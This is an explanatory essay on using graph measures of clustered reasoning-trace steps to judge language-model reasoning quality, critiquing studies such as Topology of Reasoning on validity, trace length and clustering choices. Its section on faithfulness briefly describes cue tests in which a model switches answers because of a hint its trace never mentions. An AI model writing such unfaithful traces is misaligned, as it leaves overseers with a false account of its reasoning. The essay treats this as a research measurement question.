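# Graph-Theoretic Summaries of Reasoning Traces as Measures of Reasoning Quality

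## Reasoning traces, graphs and what a valid measure must show

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to write long traces, mainly because this improves their answers in mathematics, coding and similar work. Long traces are tedious to read and hard to grade, so researchers look for ways to summarize them. One family of summaries comes from graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. The researcher cuts the trace into steps, groups similar steps into clusters, joins clusters that follow one another, and computes numbers that describe the resulting graph. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models' internal vectors and linked more cycles, larger diameters and greater "small-worldness" to better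 reasoning. Whether such numbers measure the quality of reasoning is a question about measurement as much as about language models, and psychologists and neuroscientists have faced versions of it.

### From a trace to a graph

Suppose a model has to work out the change from £10 after buying twelve pens, which come in packs of three at £2 a pack. Its trace might have seven steps, one to a line:

| Step | Text | Cluster |
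|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens come in packs of three and we need twelve. | Restating |
| 2 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | Multiplying or dividing |
| 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 pounds. | Multiplying or dividing |
| 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 pounds. | Subtracting |
| 5 | Wait, let me check the number of packs. | Checking |
| 6 | 4 × 3 = 12, so four packs is right. | Multiplying or dividing |
| 7 | So the change is 2 pounds. | Concluding |

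The clusters here are hand-made. In practice, an algorithm sorts the steps, usually using vectors that represent them, and its clusters may not be this easy to name.

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Here the nodes are the five clusters, and an edge joins two clusters when a step in one comes directly after a step in the other, which makes this a succession graph. Edges can be directed, which keeps the order (an arrow from "subtracting" to "checking"), or undirected, which shows only that the two clusters were neighbours. An edge can also have a weight, a number such as how often that move occurs in the trace or how far apart the two clusters lie. The move from step 2 to step 3 stays inside one cluster, so it is a self-loop. Minegishi and colleagues leave self-loops out of their cycle counts, and without this one the pens graph has five edges.

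The degree of a node is its number of neighbours. "Multiplying or dividing" has degree four, "restating" has degree one, and the average across this graph is two. Density is the share of possible edges that exist. Five nodes form ten pairs and the trace joins five of them, so the density is 0.5. A shortest path is the route between two nodes that uses the fewest edges or, in a weighted graph, has the smallest total weight. The shortest path from "restating" to "checking" has two edges if one ignores the arrows and three if one follows them, because the trace reached checking only through subtraction.

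Most debate about these graphs concerns a few indices. A cycle is a return to a cluster already visited, not counting immediate repetition. The pens trace has one, at step 6. The diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes that can reach each other. In the pens trace it is three if paths must follow the arrows and two if they can ignore them. Small-worldness is high when a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another and every node is only a few edges from every other. Both properties are judged against a random graph.

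Suppose the model had written 12 ÷ 3 = 5, carried the mistake through and got the check wrong too. Every step would still be a division, a subtraction or a check, so with clusters like these the graph would be identical. Deleting steps 5 and 6 would remove the only cycle but leave the derivation and the answer unchanged. The method could still work, because clusters of real vectors might separate sound steps from unsound ones in a way that the toy version cannot. Showing that they do requires a definition of "sound" or "good".

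### Four things called reasoning quality

People use "reasoning quality" to mean at least four properties: a correct answer, valid steps, economy, and faithfulness to what the model actually computed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes answers, validity and faithfulness. Economy comes from related work on models that write too much.

A correct answer is the easiest aspect of reasoning quality to check. Valid steps, in Nwadike and colleagues' definition, are correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Correct answers and valid steps usually go together, but Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 traces from three leading models on 79 very hard physics questions and located the first false step in each, using physicists' annotations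 and a separate debate between language models. Of the 154 traces that ended in the right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. Most of these errors did little damage: the model repaired them, they concerned a side remark, or the conclusion survived a slip in the numbers. The main argument failed in only two traces. One of these was on a question about how the parameters of a violin model change when a mute is put on the bridge, including whether the last parameter in the group goes up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, but the language model argued that an amplitude decreases. Its answer, "down", was still right because the added mass lowers the frequency too.

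Small models do much worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers from three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Some of that gap may arise because the study counted any trace below 0.8 on its own reasoning score as flawed, and because the tasks were different. Valid reasoning can also be marked wrong. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective, so a marker who trusted the key could fail a valid derivation.

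Economy means getting to the answer without needless steps. Steps 5 and 6 of the pens trace change nothing, so that trace is correct and valid but slightly wasteful. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measure waste by cutting a trace off after each step, forcing an answer, and finding the earliest point at which that answer is right. They call everything after that point overthinking, which is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. Harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice and 24% of free-form questions in their tests with text and images. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead looked for the first point at which a trial answer matched the final one, right or wrong, and found that 41–52% of the text in five models' traces came later. Both measures rely on hindsight, so they can count a check that confirms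 a result as waste even though its outcome wasn't known in advance. An early forced answer can also be right by luck.

A trace is faithful when it reflects the information that the model relied on. Nobody can judge this from the text alone. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model's problem-solving strategies are encoded in billions of computations for every word, most of which its developers do not understand. The standard test of faithfulness is therefore indirect. As *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes, researchers add a cue to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its trace never mentions the professor, they score the trace as unfaithful. That trace could still meet the other three criteria, since it could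 contain a short, flawless derivation of B, and B could be correct. A trace can also be faithful but fail on other criteria, as when a model relies on a false rule, states that rule in the trace and gets the answer wrong.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found unfaithful traces across model families, at widely different rates. How much these rates mean is debatable. Nwadike and colleagues relay the objection that cue tests require a complete account, even though an influence can work through a trace that never names it. They suggest altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, uses "unfaithful" differently, to describe a step that departs from the document. Its finding that 49.5% of traces with at least one such step still reached the right answer is therefore about validity.

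Some evidence suggests that these distinctions matter less in practice. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a language model graded traces, and its grades for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the answer. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) gives an example of a step that lacks coherence: it adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier produced the 42. The high correlations may mean that good traces are good in several ways at once. But a grader that reads only text has no access to the computation, and its grades could agree because they all reflect one general impression of tidy writing.

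How to interpret a graph index depends on which of these qualities it is meant to measure. The return at step 6 of the pens trace is a sensible check when judging validity, a slight inefficiency when judging economy, and irrelevant to whether the answer is right. A study that reports "more cycles, better reasoning" therefore needs to define "better" in one of these senses.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

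Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests, which gave them plenty of scores but no agreed standard to check them against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Checking the arithmetic is enough to confirm that the pens graph has a diameter of three, but interpreting that diameter as a sign that the model explored widely requires separate evidence.

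Their worked example imagines a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic aspiration, since ambitious students also sweat over failure. Deciding between the two takes other kinds of evidence. A correlation between scores and friends' ratings of tenseness would support the anxiety interpretation, and it would count against aspiration if scores were nearly unrelated to social class or vocational aims. Similarly, if cycle counts correlate with accuracy and someone claims that they measure reasoning quality, the first alternative a critic would propose is that they measure the length of the trace.

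Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. They reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also advise measuring the parts of a composite phenomenon separately, which is a good reason not to combine the four senses of reasoning quality into one.

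Evidence for a graph index starts with reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing. If rerunning the clustering from a different random start changes a trace's diameter from three to five, the diameter depends more on the clustering run than on the trace. But not all variation is a fault, since two traces by one model for the same question may differ because the model solved it in two ways. Cronbach and Meehl point out that stability can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory behind it.

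Content evidence concerns whether a measure covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Exploration, as most people use the word, includes trying another method and abandoning a bad one. A graph's diameter measures how far apart the visited clusters are, which is at best one part of exploration.

Criterion evidence is a correlation with an outside standard, so it can only be as good as that standard. The standard is decent for final answers but less reliable for steps. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, physicists and debating models agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of traces and on whether an error was present in 79.3%. Where both named a first false step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% for uniform guessing. Labels this noisy limit how strongly any index can correlate with them. Some constructs have no outside standard at all.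 *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) left criterion validity out of its framework for that reason, and faithfulness probably lacks a standard too.

An index should also show incremental validity, which means predicting something that simpler measures miss. Counting steps takes one line of code, while clustering hidden states requires access to the model's internals and several debatable choices, so an index built on clustering is worth using only if it improves on the simpler count. *Know When to Stop* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a different signal, unproductive self-reflection. In 960 traces by a small model on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, accuracy fell steadily as traces got longer, so almost any count that grows with length would have predicted failure. Among traces of similar length,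 wrong ones still contained more unproductive self-reflection, so that signal carried information beyond length.

Besides length, question difficulty and writing style could explain a link between graph measures and reasoning quality. Harder questions may produce both more revisits and more errors, and a model that writes short lines will have more steps for the same amount of thought. Statistical controls can address some of these problems, and experiments can address more. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A parallel experiment would train a model to write "wait" and return to earlier steps more often. If cycle counts rose but the reasoning didn't improve, that would be strong evidence against using cycles to measure reasoning quality.

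*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter condition, that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Graph indices have difficulty meeting this condition because "reasoning quality" may not name a single attribute that could cause anything. A narrower claim, such as that rechecking a calculation raises the cycle count, is much more likely to meet it. On either view, a correlation between diameter and accuracy does not by itself settle how to interpret diameter.

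### The comparison with brain networks

Neuroscientists have already debated much of this, using the same indices. *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) describes the usual procedure for building a functional brain network, a graph of which parts of the brain are active together. The researcher takes electrodes or brain regions as nodes, measures how closely the activity of each pair is related, draws an edge wherever the value passes a threshold, and computes clustering, path length and a small-world index. Such studies had reported differences between healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, and even correlations with intelligence. Van Wijk and colleagues warned that most of the measures change with the number of nodes and the average degree, even when the type of network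 stays the same. A difference between two groups may therefore reflect only the size or density of their graphs. They examined several corrections and found none that gave a reliable and fully unbiased comparison. Anyone who compares the graphs of short and long traces faces the same problem, and can draw on more than fifteen years of criticism.

Not all of it transfers, because the graphs are built from different data. A functional brain network begins as a table with a value for every pair of regions, and a threshold determines how many pairs become edges. A trace begins as an ordered path. Each step except the last has exactly one successor, so a trace of T steps yields at most T − 1 edges, and often fewer, as when the seven steps about pens gave five. The path also connects every cluster it visits, whereas a high threshold can break a brain network into pieces. Within a brain experiment,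 the recording sites usually fix the number of nodes, but a trace can keep adding nodes for as long as the model keeps writing. Objections about thresholds are therefore much weaker for succession graphs, but objections about size may be stronger.

The edges also differ in meaning. In a brain network, an edge means that two regions behaved alike, and in a succession graph, it means that one step came after another. Neither kind of edge shows that one thing led to the other. For example, the last edge of the pens graph runs from the check in step 6 to the conclusion in step 7, although the conclusion depends on the subtraction in step 4.

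## What the main hidden-state study did and found

Minegishi and colleagues build succession graphs much like the pens graph, but they cluster a model's hidden states instead of its words. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for a token (a word or part of a word) at one of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. The team posted the study in June 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

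### Where the method came from

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues had already clustered hidden states for a different purpose in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (2024). They wanted to know how a model could learn to reason just by predicting the next word, and suspected that it combines chains of argument from its training data. For part of their test, they took written solutions to maths and other problems, computed a vector for each step, and grouped the vectors with K-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a preset number of clusters by distance. They then built new solutions by copying a random step and a few of the steps after it, jumping to a step in the same cluster as the last one copied, which could come from another solution, and continuing from there.

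Four small models that trained on some of these patchworks before ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) did better than copies whose training was all fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B, for example, averaged 47.7% over five sets of questions with the patchworks and 44.8% without them. This is some evidence that the clusters group related steps, since jumping between unrelated steps should have produced useless training data. But Wang and colleagues used their graph to make training data, not to grade reasoning, so the gains are no evidence that a trace with more cycles is better.

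### The design

Minegishi and colleagues compared reasoning models with the base models they were built from. The reasoning models were four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its much larger R1 model, a process called distillation. The questions came from three datasets, listed here from easiest to hardest: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems).

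The study split each trace at its line breaks and averaged the hidden states within each step. K-means then sorted the steps from all the questions into 200 clusters, and each question's trace became one directed graph. Except when comparing layers, the study used the layer 90% of the way through the model, which is layer 58 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Some clusters are easy to recognise. On GSM8K, one held multiplications, another held additions, and another held steps that began with "Wait".

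An illustration in the study shows why cycles might matter. Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to work out how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. It first calculates 120 ÷ 0.4 as 360 minutes, or six hours. It then writes "Wait", redoes the division, gets 300 minutes and answers five hours. The second division returns the model to a cluster it had already visited, so the correction appears in the graph as a cycle.

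### Distilled models against base models

The clearest result is the share of graphs with at least one cycle. For the 32-billion pair the figures were as follows, with the range over five layers in brackets:

| Questions | Distilled model, 90% depth | Base model, 90% depth |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61% (50–80%) | 13% (7–18%) |
| MATH500 | 75% (68–82%) | 6% (4–7%) |
| AIME 2024 | 93% (93–97%) | 33% (23–33%) |

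The gap is at least 43 percentage points at every layer and on every set of questions tested, so a lucky choice of layer is unlikely to explain it. It also persisted when the number of clusters changed. Minegishi and colleagues point out that cycles become more common as the questions get harder, which is true of the distilled model at every layer they tried. In the base model, the share with cycles falls from GSM8K to MATH500 before rising on AIME, so difficulty alone doesn't produce cycles.

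The distilled model averaged about five cycles per sample. The cycle count includes only repeat visits to the cluster that the trace revisited most, so a trace that returned once to each of five clusters would have a count of one.

On GSM8K, the distilled model had larger diameters at all layers, which Minegishi and colleagues interpret as exploration of a wider range of reasoning states. Diameters also grew towards the later layers, which they interpret as broader exploration there. But this growth could also occur because the hidden states in later layers contain larger numbers. The diameter adds up distances between cluster centres, so larger numbers would increase it even if the route through the clusters stayed the same.

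The distilled model's average small-world index was about six times the base model's. Both averages are under 0.4 on the study's plot, and network researchers usually call a graph small-world only when its index exceeds 1. On their conference poster, Minegishi and colleagues summarise the pattern as higher clustering and longer paths. Longer paths lower the index, so its rise comes from the clustering alone.

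### The trend with model size

Among the distilled models, larger ones generally had more cycles and wider graphs, and they were also more accurate. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception, because all of its graphs contained cycles, a higher share than at any other size, yet it was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to language mixing, in which a model switches languages partway through a trace. They may be right, in which case all of a model's graphs can contain cycles even when its writing has a fault that the cycle count doesn't reveal.

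It is unclear how much the exception matters, because the two models perform similarly. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists published scores for both, with the 14-billion model slightly ahead on AIME 2024 (61.7% against 58.3%) and slightly behind on MATH500 (93.9% against 94.3%). If the order of the two best models depends on the test, the exception seems less damaging to the theory, but the trend also seems weaker as support for it. With only four model sizes, anything that tends to grow with size will correlate with accuracy across them, including things with no bearing on reasoning, such as the memory a model takes up.

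### Fine-tuning on s1 and s1.1

Minegishi and colleagues then turned to training data, hoping that graphs could help developers choose it. They studied s1, a set of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces that Muennighoff and colleagues had assembled to turn an ordinary Qwen2.5 model into a reasoning model cheaply. Fine-tuning on s1 increased the diameters of the model's graphs, and fine-tuning on the revised version, s1.1, increased them more. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 50.0% with s1 and 56.7% with s1.1.

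AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference is 17 right answers against 15. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that scores can change significantly between runs even with the same random seed, because tiny numerical differences grow over a long trace. They also list the distilled 32-billion model at 72.6% on this test in one table and 58.3% in another. The AIME 2024 scores alone therefore don't show that s1.1 is better. Their AIME 2025 results are much more convincing, with s1 solving 8 problems (26.7%) and s1.1 solving 15 (50.0%). The premise that s1.1 is the better dataset is probably sound.

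It is harder to say why s1.1 was better. Muennighoff and colleagues used the same questions and training procedure for both versions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most, but they replaced every trace. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote the traces for s1, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for s1.1. The share of traces with correct solutions rose from 53.6% to 63.0%, but everything else about the writing could also have changed, including where the line breaks fall and how often the traces include checks.

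R1, which generated the s1.1 traces, is also the teacher of all the distilled models in the main comparison. The larger diameters in both results may therefore reflect R1's style, which both sets of models learned to imitate. If so, the fine-tuning result adds less independent support than it seems to. Length could also explain the larger diameters. The s1 dataset averages about 4,700 tokens per question, and if R1 produced longer traces than Gemini on the same questions, a model trained on them would probably produce longer traces too.

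The data-selection experiments in *s1* could help separate these possibilities. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained models on three other sets of 1,000 Gemini traces, one picked at random, one picked for variety of subject, and one made up of the longest traces. The longest traces gave a worse model overall than the mixed selection used for s1. The model trained on them should have smaller graph diameters than the s1 model if diameter tracks the quality of training data, and larger ones if it mostly tracks length.

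### The comparison with LIMO

Under the heading "Better SFT data = Better reasoning graphs", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the poster presents a second comparison, between s1 and LIMO. LIMO is a set of 817 problems and solutions that Ye, Huang and colleagues carefully selected (*LIMO*, 2025). Minegishi and colleagues fed the text of both datasets to a model that had trained on neither, and found that s1 gave the larger graphs. This supports the heading only if s1 is the better dataset.

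The published scores mostly suggest the opposite. All three models below started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are from Muennighoff and colleagues, without their technique for lengthening traces. GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1.1 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
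| LIMO | 56.3% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 66.7% |

LIMO scores higher than the original s1 on all four tests, with fewer examples. It is level with s1.1 on AIME 2024 and MATH500, ahead on GPQA and behind on AIME 2025. Ye and colleagues report a slightly higher AIME 2024 score for LIMO, 57.1%, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. If the larger graphs came from the original s1, the result is evidence against using diameter to identify good data. If they came from s1.1, the result is weak evidence because the two datasets perform too similarly.

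s1 might give larger graphs without being better because of how the two teams chose their traces. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues picked a subject at random, ranked its questions from longest trace to shortest, and drew one with odds that halved at each step down the ranking, which strongly favoured the longest traces. They kept wrong solutions because they thought the reasoning process mattered more than the answer. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers and selected from the rest for clear organisation, explanation and frequent checking. LIMO looks like the cleaner set if judged by correct answers and valid steps.

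In an experiment that would suit a graph study well, Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each. The model trained on the best solutions beat the one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500. It also wrote 239 lines per response, compared with 9. Since Minegishi and colleagues treat each line as a step, almost any graph index would separate those two models. Comparing the top model with the one trained on third-level solutions would be more informative, because the third-level model wrote more lines (376 per response) but did worse, so more steps went with lower-quality training data.

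### Differences between models and differences within one

Minegishi and colleagues measured differences between groups of models and a trend over four model sizes, and inferred from these that the structures improve reasoning. They sometimes hedge, writing that wider exploration is "likely" to contribute to performance, but elsewhere they call cyclic structure "a critical characteristic that improves reasoning performance". Distillation on R1's output changes many things about a model at once, including its accuracy, style and output length, so cycles could be a cause of the better answers or just another result of the same training. They also describe no control for trace length, although a longer trace has more chances to return to a cluster.

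The inference has a second gap because models with larger diameters can be more accurate on average even if, among the traces of any one model, those with larger diameters are less often right. Similarly, good typists are faster and make fewer mistakes than poor ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Anyone who wants to use a graph index to pick the best of several traces by the same model needs the correlation within that model, which comparing distilled models with base models cannot supply.

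A pattern that holds between models can reverse within a single model, as it does for trace length. Among the models that Ye and colleagues trained, those that wrote thousands of tokens did better than those that wrote a few hundred. Muennighoff and colleagues found the opposite within their s1 model. They resampled its answers until every trace fitted under a length limit, then repeated this with higher limits, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell as the limit rose. They used the same 30 problems each time, so harder questions can't explain the drop. They guess that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. In one problem they examined, the model went straight to the correct approach under the lower limit and backtracked a lot under the higher one. Backtracking should add cycles, so within one model more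 cycles could easily go with more wrong answers.

This would not make the backtracking harmful, because a model that has made a mistake is better off going back, even if traces with mistakes fail more often than traces without. Testing whether returning helps requires making a model do it. Muennighoff and colleagues came close to this with budget forcing. When the model is about to stop, they block the ending and add "Wait", so that it continues and often rechecks its work. With four such interventions, the s1 model went from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 (two more problems) and from 26.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 (three more), while MATH500 barely moved. These gains are small, but they are better evidence that rechecking helps than any comparison between models. The benefit levelled off at about six interventions, and they note that too many can push the model into repetitive loops. Minegishi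 and colleagues discard only immediate repeats, so a loop through several clusters would keep adding to the cycle count after accuracy had stopped improving.

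## Defining steps and clusters

The number of cycles in a trace depends on where one step ends and the next begins, and on which steps count as alike. Before computing any index, researchers decide where to cut the text, what vector represents each piece, how to group the vectors, and how many groups to make. Published studies differ on all four decisions.

### Where to cut the text

Minegishi and colleagues split traces into steps at line breaks, which takes little compute and requires no judgement but makes the number of steps depend on layout. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) prompted the model to start each step with a numbered header, so the boundaries did not have to be guessed. However, a model made to number its steps may write a tidier trace than it otherwise would, with fewer of the false starts that a graph is supposed to capture.

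Another option is to cut at discourse markers, words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore" that mark a turn in the argument. The parser in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this and merges any piece shorter than 100 characters with the one after it. The choice of where to cut can change the graph even for the seven-line trace about pens. Cutting only at "Wait" and at the sentence that opens with "So" gives three steps: the working, the check and the conclusion. If these fall into three different clusters, the cycle disappears, because the sum in the check is no longer a separate step.

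Banfi and colleagues tested their parser on 545 traces that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model generated for GPQA questions, with about 62 steps in each. The parser's division into steps matched that of GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI language model, for 91.5% of steps. By GPT-5 Mini's standard, 8.4% of steps needed further division and fewer than 0.1% were divided too finely. In 86.7% of traces, at most a tenth of the steps were wrong by the same standard.

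These are good figures for a list of keywords, but they measure agreement with a language model, not with human readers. GPT-5 Mini also helped to choose the keywords, which favours the parser in this comparison. The parser's errors are mostly failures to split steps. On average, about five steps per trace needed further division, and a calculation, a doubt and a recalculation can't form a cycle if they are all in one step. The keywords are also specific to each model, and Banfi and colleagues did not test the parser on coding tasks.

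A language model can also label the steps directly. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, split traces into sentences and had GPT-5 assign each sentence one of eight labels, such as "analyze", "implement" or "verify", adapted from a theory of how people solve maths problems. GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 86.3% of 7,067 sentences. Labels like these could serve as nodes without any clustering, and the nodes would have clear meanings.

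Labelling errors, however, add false structure to the graph. If a model calculates for three sentences and GPT-5 labels the middle one "verify", the graph gains a cycle that was not in the reasoning. The 1,500 responses in the study average 274 sentences, so an error rate of nearly 14% would produce roughly 37 wrong labels per response on average.

### What vector to use

Minegishi and colleagues average hidden states. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models by rewarding the shape of their graphs, instead uses a text embedding. It passes each step to a separate small model that gives similar texts similar vectors.

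An embedding model that receives one step at a time gives "12 ÷ 3 = 4" the same vector wherever it appears. The reasoning model's hidden states for that line also depend on everything earlier in the trace, so they may differ between step 2 and step 60. They are therefore closer to what the model is computing, but they also mix the step with the topic of the question, the position in the trace and the language of the text. Using hidden states also requires choosing a layer, and Minegishi and colleagues' cycle figures varied by layer for the same traces.

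Some vectors have position built into them. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, the vector for step *t* comes from a running total over all the steps so far,

$$M_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} H_i^\top H_i,$$

where $H_i$ is a table of the hidden states in step *i*, after compression to 128 numbers per token. The vector is the list of the 64 largest eigenvalues of $M_t$, which measure how large the hidden states are along their main directions. Each new term can only add to the total, so no eigenvalue ever shrinks from one step to the next. The vectors therefore drift outwards as the trace goes on, and their clusters could easily end up meaning "early", "middle" and "late". A succession graph built on clusters like that would have few cycles, however often the model went back over its work.

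### How K-means makes and removes cycles

K-means begins with one centre for each of the K clusters, often placed on a randomly chosen vector, and assigns every vector to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the two operations until no vector changes cluster. No round can increase the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres,

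$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert s_j - c_{z(j)}\rVert^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the vector of step *j*, $c_{z(j)}$ is the centre of its cluster and N is the number of steps being sorted.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but one number per step is enough to show the process. Here is a six-step version of the pens problem with invented vectors:

| Step | Text | Vector | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
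| 1 | We need twelve pens. | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | They come in packs of three. | 2 | A | A |
| 3 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 9 | B | B |
| 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 10 | B | B |
| 5 | So the pens cost £8. | 4 | A | C |
| 6 | That leaves £2 in change. | 5 | A | C |

With K = 2 and starting centres of 1 and 2, only step 1 is closer to the first centre. The other five steps go to the second cluster, and its centre moves to their average, 6. Step 2 then joins step 1, and the centres move to 1.5 and 7. Step 5 joins them in the next round, and step 6 in the round after that. The centres end at 3 and 9.5, with the plain sentences in cluster A and the sums in cluster B. The path is A, A, B, B, A, A, which has a cycle because it returns to A at step 5.

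With K = 3, the best solution puts the two opening sentences in one cluster and the two closing sentences in another. The path becomes A, A, B, B, C, C and the cycle disappears, even though the trace is unchanged. Both clusterings are valid. The first separates sentences from sums, and the second also separates the sentences that set up the problem from those that finish it.

When there are many clusters and the traces are long, merging clusters will usually turn some first visits into returns. But merging can also remove cycles. A path that runs A, B, A loses its cycle if A and B merge, and no trace has any cycles if every step shares one cluster.

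K-means can also produce different clusters from different starting centres, because each round only improves on the previous one and can settle on a solution that isn't the best. Software usually tries several starts and keeps the best result. *How Hard Does It Think?* used ten starts and a fixed random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce the clusters exactly, but another seed could still produce quite different ones.

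### How many clusters

There is no standard number. Wang and colleagues, in *SARL*, set K near the square root of the number of steps, so a trace of 100 steps gets about ten clusters and a trace of 400 gets about twenty. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which examines how models settle on an action, used twelve clusters. The main recipes look like this:

| Study | Step | Vector | Number of clusters |
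|---|---|---|---|
| Minegishi and colleagues | Line | Average hidden state | 200 per set of questions |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | Sentence | Average hidden state | 12 |
| *How Hard Does It Think?* | Numbered header | Eigenvalues of a running total | 7 per dataset |
| Wang and colleagues (*SARL*) | Break in formatting | Text embedding | About √T per trace |

Statistical criteria for choosing K can favour different values. The silhouette score is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. The elbow method plots the spread within clusters against K and picks the point after which adding clusters reduces the spread only slightly. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applied both to patterns in models' uncertainty over the course of a trace. The silhouette score often favoured two clusters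 and the elbow was near three, so the researchers ran their analysis with each. Both criteria measure how compact the clusters are, which is not necessarily related to reasoning.

The clusters also depend on which steps are pooled. Minegishi and colleagues group the steps from one question set at a time into 200 clusters, which gives nearly seven clusters per question for AIME 2024 but fewer than one per question for MATH500. If the hidden states group partly by topic, an AIME trace could spend most of its length in a few clusters specific to its question, and would have to keep returning to them. This could explain part of the rise in cycles from MATH500 to AIME in both models.

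Minegishi and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison with 50, 100 and 200 clusters. Fewer clusters gave more graphs with cycles, as expected from the toy example. The distilled model had a larger share of graphs with cycles than the base model at all three cluster counts and at every layer, so that difference doesn't depend on the choice of 200. They did not repeat the test for diameter or the small-world index, or on the harder questions.

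A ranking that stays stable when the number of clusters, K, changes still doesn't show that the clusters are units of reasoning. If steps were sorted by their first letter, the 26 clusters would have nothing to do with reasoning, but a model that wrote longer traces would return to them more often. The same would be true if the letters were paired to make 13 clusters. Changing K doesn't change the step boundaries or the vectors, so if the vectors mostly record style, they will do so whether K is 50 or 200.

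### What the clusters might be tracking

Banfi and colleagues have the most direct evidence that style is a real concern. Before settling on keywords, they tried to find step boundaries with sentence embeddings. They piloted K-means, methods for finding internally similar stretches of text, methods for scoring possible boundaries and merging the pieces, and an automated search for a better rule. None gave boundaries stable enough for their graphs. Sentences were often close together in the embedding space more because they had similar lengths or the same discourse markers than because of what they contributed to the reasoning.

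They describe these pilots in a paragraph and give no figures, and they were looking for places to cut, not for types of step. They also used text embeddings, so hidden states might do better, though the same problem could affect them. The steps in Minegishi and colleagues' "Wait" cluster may be grouped together because they recheck earlier work or just because they begin with the same word, and the cluster alone doesn't show which. Similarly, if English and Chinese steps fall into different clusters, a model that switches between the languages will produce cycles without reconsidering anything, which may be what happened with the 14-billion-parameter model.

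The sentences may not form distinct clusters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* also tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and leaves everything else unassigned, and it labelled 77.1% of sentences as noise. HDBSCAN often performs poorly on vectors this long, so the figure doesn't prove that the sentences form one continuous cloud. But K-means would have divided such a cloud into twelve clusters anyway, and a small shift in a boundary could then add or remove a cycle.

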